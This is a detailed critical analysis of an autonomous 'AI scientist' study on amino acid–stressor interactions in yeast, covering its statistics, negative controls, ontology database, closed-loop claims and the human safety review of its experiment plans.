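Alanine is close to neutral and would hardly change the pH. Arginine in its pure form is a base, and 10 millimolar would be enough to neutralise 10 millimolar formic acid. The figure in Brunnsåker's thesis mostly labels the control as arginine. If that label is correct and the stock was pure arginine rather than arginine hydrochloride, which isn't basic, neutralisation could explain the 486%. Glutamate could have had a weaker effect of the same kind if the laboratory used its sodium salt. Measuring the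 pH of the mixtures would settle the question without growing any yeast.

### Lysine and concentrated sugar

One of the wrong predictions led to one of the clearest effects. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast less resistant to a 30% sucrose solution, which draws water out of the cells. Lysine protected the yeast instead, with an interaction of +8.9% per millimolar (p < 0.001). This comes to about 135% at 10 millimolar, while the same dose of valine, the negative control, gave only 22.5% (p < 0.05). Lysine also accumulated in the cells at the highest dose (p < 0.05).

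The size of the benefit depends on how much sucrose alone reduced the yeast's growth, which Brunnsåker and colleagues don't report in the text. If lysine has no effect by itself, an interaction of +135% would raise growth from 20% of normal to 47%, or from 40% to 94%.

The lysine can't have worked by balancing the concentration of the solution. A 30% sucrose solution contains about 880 millimoles per litre, so 10 millimolar lysine is only about 1% as concentrated, and it adds to the total outside the cell. Brunnsåker and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Erasmus, van der Merwe and van Vuuren, which found that yeast reduces the activity of lysine-related genes under sugar stress. Perhaps the cells then make too little lysine, and the supplement makes up the shortage. Yeast can also feed on sucrose, so the sucrose changed its food supply as well as its water balance. A test with salt would help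 separate these effects. In the thesis, Brunnsåker describes the same research group's earlier finding that another nutrient, inositol, protects yeast against salt.

The system inferred from the yeast databases that lysine lowers resistance to concentrated sucrose, because strains that grow poorly in it tend to contain more lysine. The growth measurements suggest that lysine protects yeast instead. This can still be a finding, because the measurements don't depend on the prediction, but it counts against the system's reasoning. A confirmed hypothesis would have supported that reasoning as well. Vulnerable cells may build up lysine because it protects them, which would explain why the strains that grow poorly contain more of it.

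If unexpected effects count as findings, the Bonferroni correction should cover all eight interactions, which gives a stricter threshold of 0.00625. Based on the reported p-values, arginine with caffeine, glutamate with formic acid, and lysine with sucrose meet that threshold, though two of the three went against the prediction. Glutamate with spermine is reported as p < 0.01, so it may or may not meet it.

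### Lithium and lactic acid

The lithium experiment was a fairer test of its prediction than most. Lithium chloride at 100 millimolar cut the area under the growth curve by 84.6% (p < 0.001), which left plenty of room for a supplement to improve growth. Arginine accumulated in the cells at the higher dose (p < 0.05), so the first half of the hypothesis held, but resistance to lithium hardly changed. This is good evidence against a large protective effect of arginine in ordinary yeast, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

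Proline also accumulated in the lactic acid experiment, but it had little effect on resistance. The only significant result there was for alanine, a 38.6% reduction at 20 millimolar (p < 0.001). The article does not make clear whether alanine slowed growth in general or made lactic acid more harmful.

These null results are useful because arginine and proline did accumulate in the cells. In the glutamate experiments, a prediction could have failed either because glutamate does not matter or because the supplement never changed its level. The second explanation is much less likely for arginine and proline, though the measurements come from cells without the stressor.

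### Why the negative controls were not neutral

The system chose each amino acid control because it had a regression coefficient of zero for the rule in question. Yet at least six of the eight controls had a significant interaction with the stressor. The supplements had six as well. The table compares them at equal doses, using the published interaction effects and compounding those given per millimolar:

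| Stressor | Dose of each amino acid | Effect of supplement | Effect of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 5 millimolar | arginine, −65% | alanine, −32% |
| Spermine | 10 millimolar | glutamate, −38% | alanine, +46% |
| Formic acid | 10 millimolar | glutamate, +148% | alanine, +486% |
| Acetic acid | 10 millimolar | glutamine, −36% | leucine, −37% |
| Sucrose | 10 millimolar | lysine, +135% | valine, +23% |
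| Lithium | 5 millimolar | arginine, little effect | alanine, −16% |

A zero coefficient describes only the deletion strains, not how an ordinary cell responds to a large dose. If yeast kept the level of some amino acid almost constant whichever gene was missing, the regression would have almost no variation to explain, and every rule would have a coefficient near zero. Forcing the level up could still affect the cell strongly.

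Amino acids also affect one another, because cells take in different amino acids through some of the same transporters and can move nitrogen from one to another. In the study, for example, alanine lowered the levels of glutamate inside the cells in the spermine experiment (p < 0.001) and of arginine in the lithium experiment (p < 0.05).

Those two changes spoiled alanine as a control, but they also offer evidence about the hypotheses. The lithium hypothesis, before it was reversed, was that less arginine means less resistance. Alanine happened to lower arginine, and resistance to lithium fell, as that original version predicted. Alanine also lowered glutamate, and resistance to spermine rose, which fits the idea that glutamate makes spermine more harmful.

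This is only suggestive, because alanine could have affected resistance in other ways. A follow-up experiment could add alanine and arginine together in the presence of lithium. If alanine causes harm by lowering arginine, the extra arginine should reverse it. The result would also show whether a shortage of arginine matters even though a surplus doesn't.

The controls also give a rough estimate of how often an amino acid interacts with a stressor when the rules did not select it. If three-quarters of randomly chosen amino acids interact, half of them in each direction, eight random hypotheses would produce an average of 8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 3 correct predictions, the same number the study obtained. Requiring the control to have a weaker or opposite effect would lower the expected number slightly, to between two and three. Eight controls are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison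 gives no evidence that the rules found interactions more often than chance.

Some of the interactions may also result from a shared comparison group. The analysis compares both the supplement and the control with the same ten cultures, which received the stressor alone. If those cultures grew unusually well because of a dispensing error, both amino acids would seem to make the stressor more harmful. In four of the five experiments above where both effects were significant, the effects were in the same direction. Extra amino acids may have had a general effect in those cases, or the comparison group may have been unusual.

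More controls would help tell these explanations apart. A plate with 80 cultures could hold 16 groups of five instead of eight groups of ten, which would leave room for five control amino acids rather than one. Each effect would be estimated less precisely, but it would be much easier to see whether the chosen supplement stood out.

### How new are the findings?

The claims of novelty come from the researchers themselves, and they vary in strength. In the abstract, Brunnsåker and colleagues call the glutamate–spermine and aminoadipate–formic acid interactions "novel". In the discussion, they describe the glutamate–spermine interaction as "underexplored" and say they have demonstrated the other "for the first time". They call the arginine–caffeine interaction "previously uncharacterized". "Underexplored" is a weaker claim than "novel", because an underexplored interaction may already appear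 in an older experiment that nobody followed up.

They don't claim that the link between glutamate and formic acid is new, since Zeng and colleagues reported in 2022 that glutamate plays a role in yeast's tolerance of the acid. The two results may well be related, but the new experiment only weakly supports the earlier finding because of the size of the control's effect.

For lysine and sucrose, the researchers say that direct functional links "remain sparse". This interaction is probably the most promising of the unexpected results. Lysine had a much larger effect than its control, accumulated in the cells and had a p-value low enough to remain significant after correction for eight tests. The study did not establish a mechanism for this or any other interaction. Brunnsåker warns in the thesis that metabolite levels are hard to connect to mechanisms, and that seeing the regulation behind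 them may require measuring gene activity and proteins.

Clinical Laboratory International describes a commentary in which Elemento noted that the confirmed hypotheses of two other AI scientists, Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, largely recombined facts already in the literature. Both systems use language models. The Chalmers system also recombines published data, but a statistical association between a group of mutants and an amino acid is further from an existing conclusion than a known drug mechanism is. Its hypotheses may therefore be more original, though they are also less likely to be right.

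### Has anyone confirmed them?

The study includes no independent repeat of its experiments. Wik's article quotes only two of the authors, so it offers no outside assessment. Peer reviewers examined the paper before publication, but reviewers normally check the methods and reasoning without repeating the laboratory work.

In King's earlier work on the robot scientist Adam, researchers used separate manual experiments to confirm that its hypotheses were new and correct, according to Research & Development World. A person using fresh stock solutions and different equipment could catch errors shared by all the cultures on a robot's plate.

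As a small check, the researchers could use the existing data to compare how much formic acid slowed growth on the two plates that had cultures with the acid and no supplement. The untreated cultures, which probably appeared on all eight plates, would show how much ordinary growth varies between runs. If the variation is large compared with an interaction effect, a single plate is weak evidence for that interaction.

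New experiments would be better. Repeating all eight would take another eight plates, each with 20 hours of growth. Growth curves alone would be enough to check the interactions, so a first repeat could skip the mass spectrometry. The best ones to repeat first are lysine with sucrose and glutamate with spermine, because a general effect of amino acids is less likely to explain them. The formic acid experiments should wait until someone has measured the pH.

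### What could the results be used for?

Wik's headline includes the phrase "new biological discoveries", but the article doesn't name any of the interactions. The interactions have modest practical importance so far, because they only describe how one laboratory strain grows in a simple medium and most need confirmation.

Some of the stressors matter in industry. Winemakers grow yeast in concentrated sugar, and turning wood or straw into biofuel releases formic and acetic acid, which slow fermentation. A cheap nutrient that made yeast more tolerant could be valuable. The lysine dose in the study was about 1.5 grams per litre, so a 100,000-litre tank would need roughly 150 kilograms, and the improvement in fermentation would have to cover that cost.

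The finding may not carry over to a tank of grape juice. The study's medium contained only the amino acids that the robots added, whereas grape juice already contains a mixture. Industrial strains may also respond differently, particularly if producers have selected them for sugar tolerance. A larger area under the growth curve means more yeast over 20 hours, not necessarily more alcohol.

The results have no direct medical use. The caffeine concentration, for example, was about a hundred times that in the blood of someone who has had a few cups of coffee. Yeast shares much of its basic machinery with human cells, so an interaction could point to something worth testing in human cells, but someone would first need to show how it works in yeast.

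## How do results shape the next question?

The Chalmers system can search an experiment's results for a new hypothesis, or use them to assess an existing hypothesis without running another experiment. The study contains one example of each, and both involve formic acid.

### From a failed prediction to aminoadipate

The system had predicted that glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid, but resistance rose. Because the robots had measured the metabolites in every culture, the system could look for other compounds that might explain why some cultures were more resistant than others.

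It again used ElasticNet, the penalised regression that had linked rules to amino acids. This time the model used metabolite signals from the cultures treated with formic acid to predict each culture's growth, measured by its AUC. A large positive coefficient means that cultures with more of that metabolite tended to grow better, after accounting for the other metabolites.

A chart in Brunnsåker's thesis shows the ten highest-ranked metabolites. Ademetionine, which cells use to attach methyl groups to other molecules, came first. Aminoadipate, which yeast makes and then converts into lysine, came second. Brunnsåker and colleagues chose aminoadipate because it was the highest-ranked compound available locally, so the laboratory presumably had no ademetionine.

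A program then built a rule that links more aminoadipate in the cells to increased resistance to 10 millimolar formic acid. The rule has the same form as those from the yeast databases, so it could enter the system at the start and go through the usual steps. The rule kept the stressor and dose of the earlier experiment and changed only the supplement. This follow-up was narrow, but it led to a compound that the original method could not have proposed, because the original hypotheses cover only standard amino acids and aminoadipate isn't one of them.

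The article is inconsistent about which experiment supplied the data. In the text, it is the test of hypothesis 3, about glutamate and formic acid, but in the summary table and a figure caption, it is the test of hypothesis 4, about glutamine and acetic acid. The data almost certainly came from the test of hypothesis 3, because the regression used cultures treated with formic acid.

### How good was the lead?

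The regression in the thesis had a cross-validated R² of 0.48, so it explained about half of the variation in growth among cultures not used to fit it. That is a respectable fit for noisy data, but R² measures how well all the metabolites together predict growth, so it is little evidence about aminoadipate in particular.

Much of the fit may come from a single group of cultures. The negative control had raised growth under formic acid by 486%, far more than glutamate had. If neither amino acid affects growth by itself, the published effects imply the following averages, with formic acid alone set at 1:

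| Added to the formic acid | Relative AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| 1 millimolar glutamate | 1.1 |
| 10 millimolar glutamate | 2.5 |
| 10 millimolar negative control | 5.9 |

About 90% of the variation among these four averages comes from the gap between the control and the other three groups. If the regression included the control cultures, a model could therefore score well just by using metabolites to separate them from the other cultures. Aminoadipate might then have ranked highly only because the control cultures contained more of it.

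The list of metabolites partly supports this suspicion. Arginine, citrulline and acetylornithine are all in the top ten, and yeast makes arginine from the other two. This would be expected if the control was arginine, as most labels in Brunnsåker's figure indicate, rather than alanine, as the article states. It isn't proof, because alanine also changed arginine levels in the lithium experiment.

The researchers could check the lead with their existing data by subtracting each group's average from its cultures and repeating the regression. This would show whether aminoadipate still goes with better growth among cultures that received the same treatment. With about ten cultures per group, only a strong association would be visible.

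Even if the association between aminoadipate and growth is real, growth could be affecting aminoadipate rather than the reverse. The robots took the samples after 20 hours, and cells that have grown well may contain more aminoadipate because they are healthier. An experiment was the right way to test the direction of causation.

### Did aminoadipate protect the yeast?

The interaction between aminoadipate and formic acid raised the AUC by 7% per millimolar (p < 0.05), as the hypothesis predicted. At 5 millimolar, the higher dose shown in the thesis, this compounds to about 40% (1.07⁵ ≈ 1.40). Proline, the negative control, had no clear effect. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the result a "partial rescue" and say it confirms the hypothesis.

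The result probably means that formic acid and aminoadipate together did less damage than their separate effects would predict. "Rescue" suggests that yeast in formic acid grows better with aminoadipate than without it, which the interaction does not establish. Aminoadipate is highly toxic to yeast by itself, and the 40% offsets only part of that harm. For the yeast to benefit overall, 5 millimolar aminoadipate alone would have to leave more than 71% of normal growth (1 ÷ 1.40). The article's main text doesn't give the figure, but a compound that left 71% would probably not be called highly toxic.

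Even that conclusion is uncertain, because both compounds leave so little growth. An invented example shows how small a background signal could produce the saturation effect that the researchers warn of. Suppose that 4 units of every AUC come from something other than growth:

| Culture | Measured AUC | AUC from growth |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100 | 96 |
| Formic acid | 20 | 16 |
| Aminoadipate | 30 | 26 |
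| Both | 8.3 | 16 × 26 ÷ 96 = 4.3 |

The growth figures in the last column contain no interaction. But the program works from the measured values, and from these it calculates an expected value of 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 for the two compounds together. It finds 8.3, which is about 39% higher and almost exactly the size of the reported effect.

Lower doses would settle this, because a background of a few units would hardly matter if each compound alone left, say, 70% of normal growth. But the rule had copied the 10 millimolar dose of formic acid from the previous experiment, even though that dose was already known to be harsh.

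The metabolite measurements make the result even harder to interpret. According to the article's summary table, the level of aminoadipate inside the cells fell when the robots added aminoadipate to the culture. The cells may have converted it to lysine, which inhibits the first step of its own production, and so made less aminoadipate themselves. The normalisation could also explain the drop, since a toxic supplement may change many metabolites at once.

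Whatever its cause, the fall in aminoadipate inside the cells undermines the reasoning that led to the experiment. The regression suggested that cells containing more aminoadipate resist formic acid better. The predicted interaction still appeared even though the supplement apparently lowered the internal level, at least in cells without formic acid, so "confirming the hypothesis" is too strong.

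The prediction about growth was also fairly likely to come true by chance. Glutamate and the negative control had both interacted positively with formic acid in the earlier experiment, so a third positive interaction is not very surprising. A better test of the method would compare several high-ranking metabolites with several low-ranking ones in the same experiment.

### Looking in the database first

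The system also uses earlier results to avoid running new experiments. One of the original hypotheses was that proline lowers resistance to formic acid, because strains that grow poorly in the acid tend to contain more proline. Before planning a test, the system searched its database for relevant measurements and found some from the aminoadipate experiment, where proline had been the negative control.

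The stored cultures showed no drop in resistance when proline was present. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that the data are inconsistent with the hypothesis and that the system can lower its priority. This saved a plate of about 80 cultures, 20 hours in Eve and, based on the study's average, about 120 injections into the mass spectrometer.

Gower fairly describes the hypothesis as only "partially" assessed. The stored data cover a single dose of proline, 5 millimolar according to the thesis, and proline did not clearly accumulate in the cells at that dose. It did accumulate in the lactic acid experiment, where the dose was probably higher. The data therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the proline level inside the cells rises.

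Formic acid had also suppressed most of the growth already, which left little room for proline to lower it further. The hypothesis predicted extra harm, which is much harder to detect under these conditions than protection. The stored data are a reason to test something else first, but they don't refute the hypothesis.

Although proline was a questionable choice of control, using it did provide a rough test of a second hypothesis on the same plate.

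For now, such lucky matches will be rare. The study's seven stressors and the sixteen amino acids in the original hypotheses make 112 possible pairs, of which the experiments covered 15, counting the controls. The yeast databases include many other stressors for which the system has no growth data. The system's own database will become more useful as it grows, particularly if other laboratories contribute results in the same form.

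### How the system writes down a hypothesis

A person could have found the proline data by remembering what the control was, but a program can find it only if the database describes hypotheses and experiments in compatible terms.

The system stores facts in a graph database as links between items. A culture might be linked to proline, formic acid and its growth data. The names of the links and items come from ontologies, so "formic acid" in a hypothesis and "formic acid" in an experimental plan refer to the same entry.

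The Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology, which supplied the terms for the original yeast facts, could not express the comparison that the robots make. Its qualifiers compare a mutant with an ordinary strain, so "increased resistance" means more resistance than the ordinary strain has. The robots grow the same strain throughout and compare cultures with and without a supplement.

Brunnsåker and colleagues therefore added the idea of an organism state, a collection of genetic and observable features an organism has at a particular time. One state can have more or less of some feature than another, whatever the reason for the difference. They also added relations that connect a feature to a chemical, such as accumulation of arginine or resistance to caffeine.

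The original caffeine hypothesis was that cells with less arginine are more resistant to caffeine. In simplified form, using the relation names from a diagram in Gower's thesis, the record looks like this:

```
S0  stateHasObservable      Pref1
S0  stateHasObservable      Pref2

S1  stateHasObservable      P1
P1  accumulationOfChemical  arginine
P1  decreasedComparedTo     Pref1

S2  stateHasObservable      P2
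P2  resistanceToChemical    caffeine
P2  increasedComparedTo     Pref2

S1  implies                 S2
```

S0 is the reference state, with its usual arginine level (Pref1) and caffeine resistance (Pref2). S1 has less arginine, and S2 has more caffeine resistance. The last line is the hypothesis.

The database stores these statements in OWL-DL, a version of the Web Ontology Language based on description logic. Description logic is a family of formal languages for defining classes of things and the relations between them. It is less expressive than full first-order logic, and in return a program can always work out whether one statement follows from others. In the usual notation, the last line could become

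S1 ⊑ ∃implies.S2

which means that everything in the class S1 has an "implies" link to something in the class S2.

"Implies" stands for the arrow in A → B, the claim that bringing about one state leads to another. It differs from logical implication because the software doesn't derive B from A. Instead, a statistical analysis determines whether the relation holds. Brunnsåker and colleagues treat "implies" as a general term that other fields could define more precisely. In economics, it might allow for effects that appear only on average across many people.

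The record still states the caffeine hypothesis as first proposed, in terms of less arginine, so a search has to include experiments with added arginine as relevant.

The researchers call their extension "pragmatic" and say they did not formally evaluate how much it can express or how well it covers the field. It handled the nine hypotheses in the study, all of the same basic type.

### Asking before fetching

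To search the database, the system uses SPARQL, the standard query language for data of this kind. It begins with an ASK query, which returns only yes or no. For proline and formic acid, a simplified version with invented relation names could be:

```
ASK {
  ?culture  supplementedWith  proline .
  ?culture  treatedWith       formic_acid .
}
```

The question mark stands for a value that the database searches for. If any culture satisfies both lines, the answer is yes, and the system sends a SELECT query to retrieve the measurements. If not, it plans an experiment.

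A yes means that relevant data exist, but not that there are enough. The published flow chart has only yes and no branches, so it has no path for a case like proline, where the data are relevant but weak. A third branch could send such a hypothesis to a smaller experiment that fills the gap, such as testing only a higher dose of proline.

The hierarchy of terms could make the searches more flexible. ChEBI, the chemical ontology, classes both formic and acetic acid as carboxylic acids, so a query about carboxylic acids could return both sets of results. This would help to establish whether amino acids really protect yeast from one acid and make the other more harmful.

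### What new kinds of experiment would need

Experimental plans arrive as JSON files and measurements as tables. A program called RMLMapper converts both into linked statements for the database, using mapping files that specify the ontology term for each field or column. Plans mostly use terms from the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations, and measurements use terms from an ontology that the research group made for Genesis, another of its robot scientists.

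A new kind of experiment or hypothesis would need new mapping files and new SPARQL queries. If the laboratory began to measure gene activity, for example, someone would have to decide how to represent a gene's activity in a given culture, then write the mapping and a query to retrieve the data. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that adding such data would require only minimal changes to how the system generates hypotheses, which may be true, but the database work would be in addition to those changes.

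Published findings would be harder to add, because scientists write them in ordinary prose. A paper may say "yeast" when it means *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, and a program can't safely assume that they are the same. In *LLM-retrieval based scientific knowledge grounding*, Reder, Collins and colleagues tested whether a language model could match such wording to standard terms. They had GPT-4o state the main hypothesis of each of 15 yeast papers and pick out the scientific terms, 123 in all. For each term, a search found the five closest entries in an ontology, and GPT-4o chose among them.

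Three scientists scored the output, and Reder and colleagues report strong performance. But only nine of the 123 terms were small molecules, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works on the kind of hypothesis that the Chalmers system handles. The method also links hypotheses to standard terms without extracting the measurements that the system would need to skip an experiment.

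### Is the loop closed?

If a closed loop only requires one result to determine the next test, the study closed the loop once, when the formic acid results led to the aminoadipate experiment. The other seven new experiments came from a list the system made before the robots grew anything, and they could have been the same whatever the earlier results were.

The study reports no further cycle of the loop. The system could have run the same regression on the aminoadipate data to propose another compound, and the methods section describes the regression as a normal part of the analysis. But the article describes only one hypothesis that came from new results, and its main text doesn't explain why the researchers followed up on formic acid rather than another stressor.

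In Wik's announcement for the university, Tiukova says that the AI scientist could "iteratively refine its understanding based on new evidence". Brunnsåker writes more cautiously in the 2025 thesis that feedback is still underused and that the system "does not explicitly update its own models". The journal article describes no later step that would change this.

Tiukova's statement is accurate if "understanding" means the database, which grows with every experiment, but misleading if it means the models that produce the hypotheses. The wrong prediction about lysine and sucrose, for instance, changed none of the rules or coefficients, so the system would make the same prediction again from the same yeast data.

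Part of the difficulty is that the new results don't match the format of the old model's training data. The regression learned from deletion strains, with one row for each missing gene. A culture of the reference strain with added lysine is not a deletion strain, so the system can't include it as another row. It would need a second model of how well the rules predict the effects of supplements.

GPT-4o doesn't appear to learn from earlier experiments either, even when planning the eighth, since the article's description of its standard context doesn't include previous results.

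Gower sets a higher standard for closed-loop discovery, describing it as a form of active learning, in which a program chooses what data to collect next to improve its predictions. Some earlier robot scientists came closer to this by revising a model of the cell. By this standard, the Chalmers loop is still mostly open. It has also run very few cycles, while *Genesis* describes "many" closed-loop cycles as essential for building accurate models of cells.

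### What would a fuller loop do?

A simple improvement would be to track how often the system predicts the right direction. Of the five experiments that started from the yeast databases and found a significant interaction, two had the predicted direction. If all accuracy rates were considered equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of getting the next direction right at (2 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 43%. With so few results, this is barely distinguishable from a coin toss, so the system shouldn't rely on its predicted directions yet.

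The system could also learn about particular compounds. Arginine accumulated in the cells without changing their resistance to lithium, so the system should assign lower confidence to every other rule that connects arginine to lithium.

A fuller loop would also need to respond to surprises. In the glutamate and formic acid experiment, the negative control had the largest effect, and a biologist would probably have asked about that first. The system instead looked for a metabolite, the only kind of explanation its follow-up method can produce. If the control worked by making the culture less acidic, ranking metabolites would not reveal it, since the robots didn't measure acidity.

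The system would then have to choose among many possible follow-ups. Brunnsåker's proposal to divide an experiment's expected information by its cost would help, but it needs some care about what counts as information. The thesis measures information by how surprising an outcome is, and outcomes can be unpredictable merely because the measurement is poor. Cultures that hardly grow may give erratic results, and a system that looked for surprise would keep returning to them. It should instead estimate how much a result would reveal about the hypothesis:

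information = H(q) − H(r)

Here q is the probability of a positive result, r is the probability that the experiment gives the wrong answer, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This version assumes false positives and false negatives are equally likely. If an experiment is no better than a coin toss, q and r are both 0.5, so the information is zero even though the outcome is unpredictable.

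The proline hypothesis shows how this could work. Suppose that the hypothesis initially has a 50% chance of being true, that a new experiment gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that the stored data do so 70% of the time. Suppose also that a database search costs a hundredth as much as a plate:

| Option | Chance that the hypothesis is true | Information (bits) | Cost (plates) | Bits per plate |
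|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the stored data | 50% | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Run the experiment without searching | 50% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Run the experiment after the stored data count against the hypothesis | 30% | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 |

Searching the stored data first is clearly the best choice, even though the data are weak. But the negative result lowers the value of a proper experiment only from 0.53 to 0.46 bits. With these numbers, the proline hypothesis should fall below untested hypotheses that cost the same to test and are as likely to be true as false, but stay above those the system is already nearly sure about.

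## What do people still do, and how autonomous is the system?

People still keep the laboratory supplied, connect some of its machines and approve every plan. Brunnsåker and colleagues list these as the only human interventions. The table adds the researchers' choices before the first experiment and the interpretation after the last one.

| Stage | What people do | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | choose the databases, rule forms, prompts, strain, compounds and statistics | scientific judgement |
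| Planning | review each plan before it runs | safety decision |
| Preparing | make stock solutions and reference samples | physical chore |
| Running | move some plates, carry scripts and data between machines | physical chore |
| Interpreting | suggest mechanisms, compare results with the literature, write the article | scientific judgement |

### Chores at the bench

Before the Hamilton can dispense a compound, someone has to dissolve it in sterile water. This step also limits what the system can investigate. Rapamycin, for example, would be a natural follow-up to the arginine and caffeine result, but it hardly dissolves in water. To test it, a person would have to choose another solvent and add cultures to check that the solvent itself had no effect.

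The reference samples for the mass spectrometer take more manual work, including pouring boiling ethanol over the cells and keeping them in a hot water bath for four minutes. The robots already extract the experimental samples in a similar way, so they could probably do this too. But the reference extract keeps at −80 °C, so people don't need to make it for every run.

The article describes the manual plate transfers only as "occasional". A plate moves three times, from the Hamilton to Eve, back to a Hamilton, and on to the mass spectrometer. Even if people made all three moves in each of the eight experiments, that would be only 24 in the whole study.

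Some machines aren't on a network, so people also carry files between them. If someone loaded the layout for the wrong plate, the robots could run normally while the analysis attached the wrong labels to the cultures. Matching codes on plates and files would catch this mistake. One advantage of carrying files by hand is that nothing GPT-4o writes can reach an unconnected machine until a person takes it there.

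The list of chores is probably incomplete, because the Chalmers laboratory presumably also needs restocking and repairs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments. People there prepared reagents, restocked supplies and dealt with a few equipment failures.

In the 2025 thesis, Brunnsåker calls the remaining human steps "easily automated if need be". The journal article more cautiously describes them as "in principle addressable" through custom robotics or a laboratory layout with fewer handoffs.

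### Does the system need intellectual input?

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that people need to provide "no intellectual input" beyond "defining the framework's scope and limitations". The strength of this claim depends on what counts as scope.

The researchers greatly narrowed the question before the search began. They chose the facts, rule forms, amino acid data, strain, prompts and statistics, so the answer would take the form "this amino acid changes growth under that chemical". The system had to fill in the amino acid, the chemical and whether growth increased or decreased.

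If all of that counts as scope, the claim is accurate but modest. The system still finds a pattern among thousands of strains and turns it into a workable experiment, which would take a biologist real effort. A doctoral student also inherits an organism, a laboratory and a set of methods, and still gets credit for their own thinking. Unlike this system, though, a student can question the methods when a result looks odd.

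After the setup, people may also have chosen which amino acids to test twice and which stressor to follow up, which would go beyond defining the scope. The researchers also decided which findings to call new, and they report using AI on the manuscript only to check grammar and improve clarity.

Brunnsåker lists having "conceived and designed the experimental designs" as a personal contribution to the study. Such statements are brief, but this one fits the other signs that a person set the layout and GPT-4o filled it in.

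The researchers could measure how much their choices matter without growing any yeast. For instance, they could repeat the rule search with a different set of 25 genes in the bottom clause and count how many of the highest-ranked hypotheses stay the same. If few do, the researchers' choice of genes accounts for some of what the article credits to the system.

### What does the safety review check?

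A person reviews each plan because the laboratory's safety regulations require it, even though GPT-4o has already compared the drafts for safety. The review isn't evidence that GPT-4o proposed anything dangerous. The main text doesn't include the reviewer's criteria or how many plans failed.

The reviewer presumably considers how toxic the compounds are, how much of each the plan needs and whether any of them react dangerously. In an earlier study from the same group, which Brunnsåker summarises in the thesis, the researchers passed over some of a model's highly ranked predictions when choosing which to test, for safety reasons such as a compound's potential to cause cancer.

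The plans in the yeast study were fairly low-risk. At 10 millimolar, formic acid makes up only about 0.05% of the culture by weight. The concentrated acid can burn skin, but whoever prepares the stock solution is most exposed to it. The extraction uses boiling ethanol, which is flammable, but that step is the same in every experiment, whatever GPT-4o plans.

The review would matter more with a larger library of compounds. For example, sodium azide, which biologists use to block respiration, forms toxic hydrazoic acid when mixed with a strong enough acid. Each compound might pass a check on its own at the planned dose, so the reviewer also has to consider mixtures, including any that could form in the waste container from the leftovers of different experiments.

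### Could software do the review?

Brunnsåker and colleagues propose adding agents that would query chemical-safety databases and check plans against the laboratory's rules. They say this "remains an area of active development".

For plans as uniform as these, an ordinary program could do much of the job. It would need a table of approved compounds, a maximum dose for each and a list of forbidden combinations. It could send anything outside the table to a person. A language model might help to summarise the hazards of an unfamiliar compound, but its mistakes would also be hardest to notice for such compounds.

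*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a stricter check. Its system, VERID, simulates a run before the equipment moves and tests it against fixed limits, such as container volumes and shaking speeds. It also rejects hazardous combinations of reagents. At Chalmers, a check at this stage could also catch errors the formaliser made after the human review. VERID still includes human review, and it gives scientists a reconstruction of each run with video.

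Automating the review would save little working time. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing plans for all 1,933 hypotheses would take about 322 hours, or eight working weeks. Growing the cultures one plate at a time, at 20 hours each, would take about 4.4 years. Waiting for a reviewer causes more delay than the review itself, since a plan that is ready on Friday evening may sit until Monday.

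Approving several experiments at once would avoid most of the waiting. In the laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves each campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget. The agent can then run the approved samples and repeat failed measurements, but it can't add samples or exceed the budget. People can withdraw the agent's permission at any time, and an emergency stop blocks further submissions. The Chalmers researchers could likewise approve a set of compounds and maximum doses, then let the system choose among them for a month.

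### The case for safeguards first

Brunnsåker and colleagues cite *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Communications*) to support their remark about "active development". In that article, Tang, Jin and colleagues argue for more caution and hold that developers must put risk control ahead of autonomy. Their main worry is that an AI scientist can follow every step of a procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have foreseen.

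They recommend closer expert oversight while automatic safeguards are immature, and autonomous operation only for well-understood, low-risk work. A system would gain more autonomy as it met safety targets. For tools that could cause serious harm, they suggest a committee of experts might approve each use. They accept that more thorough checks would make such systems slower.

The Chalmers system already follows much of this advice. Its robots can do only a limited set of tasks, the experiments are low-risk, and a person approves each one. The two groups disagree mainly about what should happen before that person stops approving experiments. Brunnsåker and colleagues treat the review as one of the last manual steps to remove, while Tang and colleagues would first want proof that its replacement works.

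Getting that proof would take fairly little work. A safety agent could review several hundred plans alongside human experts, including some with hazards added deliberately. If it caught all of 300 varied hazardous plans, its true miss rate on similar plans would probably be below 1%. SciMT-Safety, the existing benchmark for scientific agents that Tang and colleagues discuss, wouldn't provide this proof because it tests whether a model refuses malicious requests, and the likelier problem at Chalmers is an accident during a harmless investigation.

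Tang and colleagues offer arguments and proposals but don't measure how often AI scientists cause accidents. They write that their analysis doesn't currently apply to robustly designed systems with comprehensive safety measures. Their article is a good reason to test a safety agent before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that this yeast laboratory is dangerous.

The issue may grow for two reasons. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety assumes that a person is present to judge and intervene, but no one may be there when a robot runs overnight. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will probably increase the amount and speed of biological work, which creates more opportunities for accidents. If the risk per experiment stays the same, ten times as many experiments will cause ten times as many accidents on average.

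*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests a compromise in which software checks the ethics of low-risk studies that follow a template, and human committees review sensitive ones. The same division would suit safety reviews at Chalmers, where nearly every experiment has the same form.

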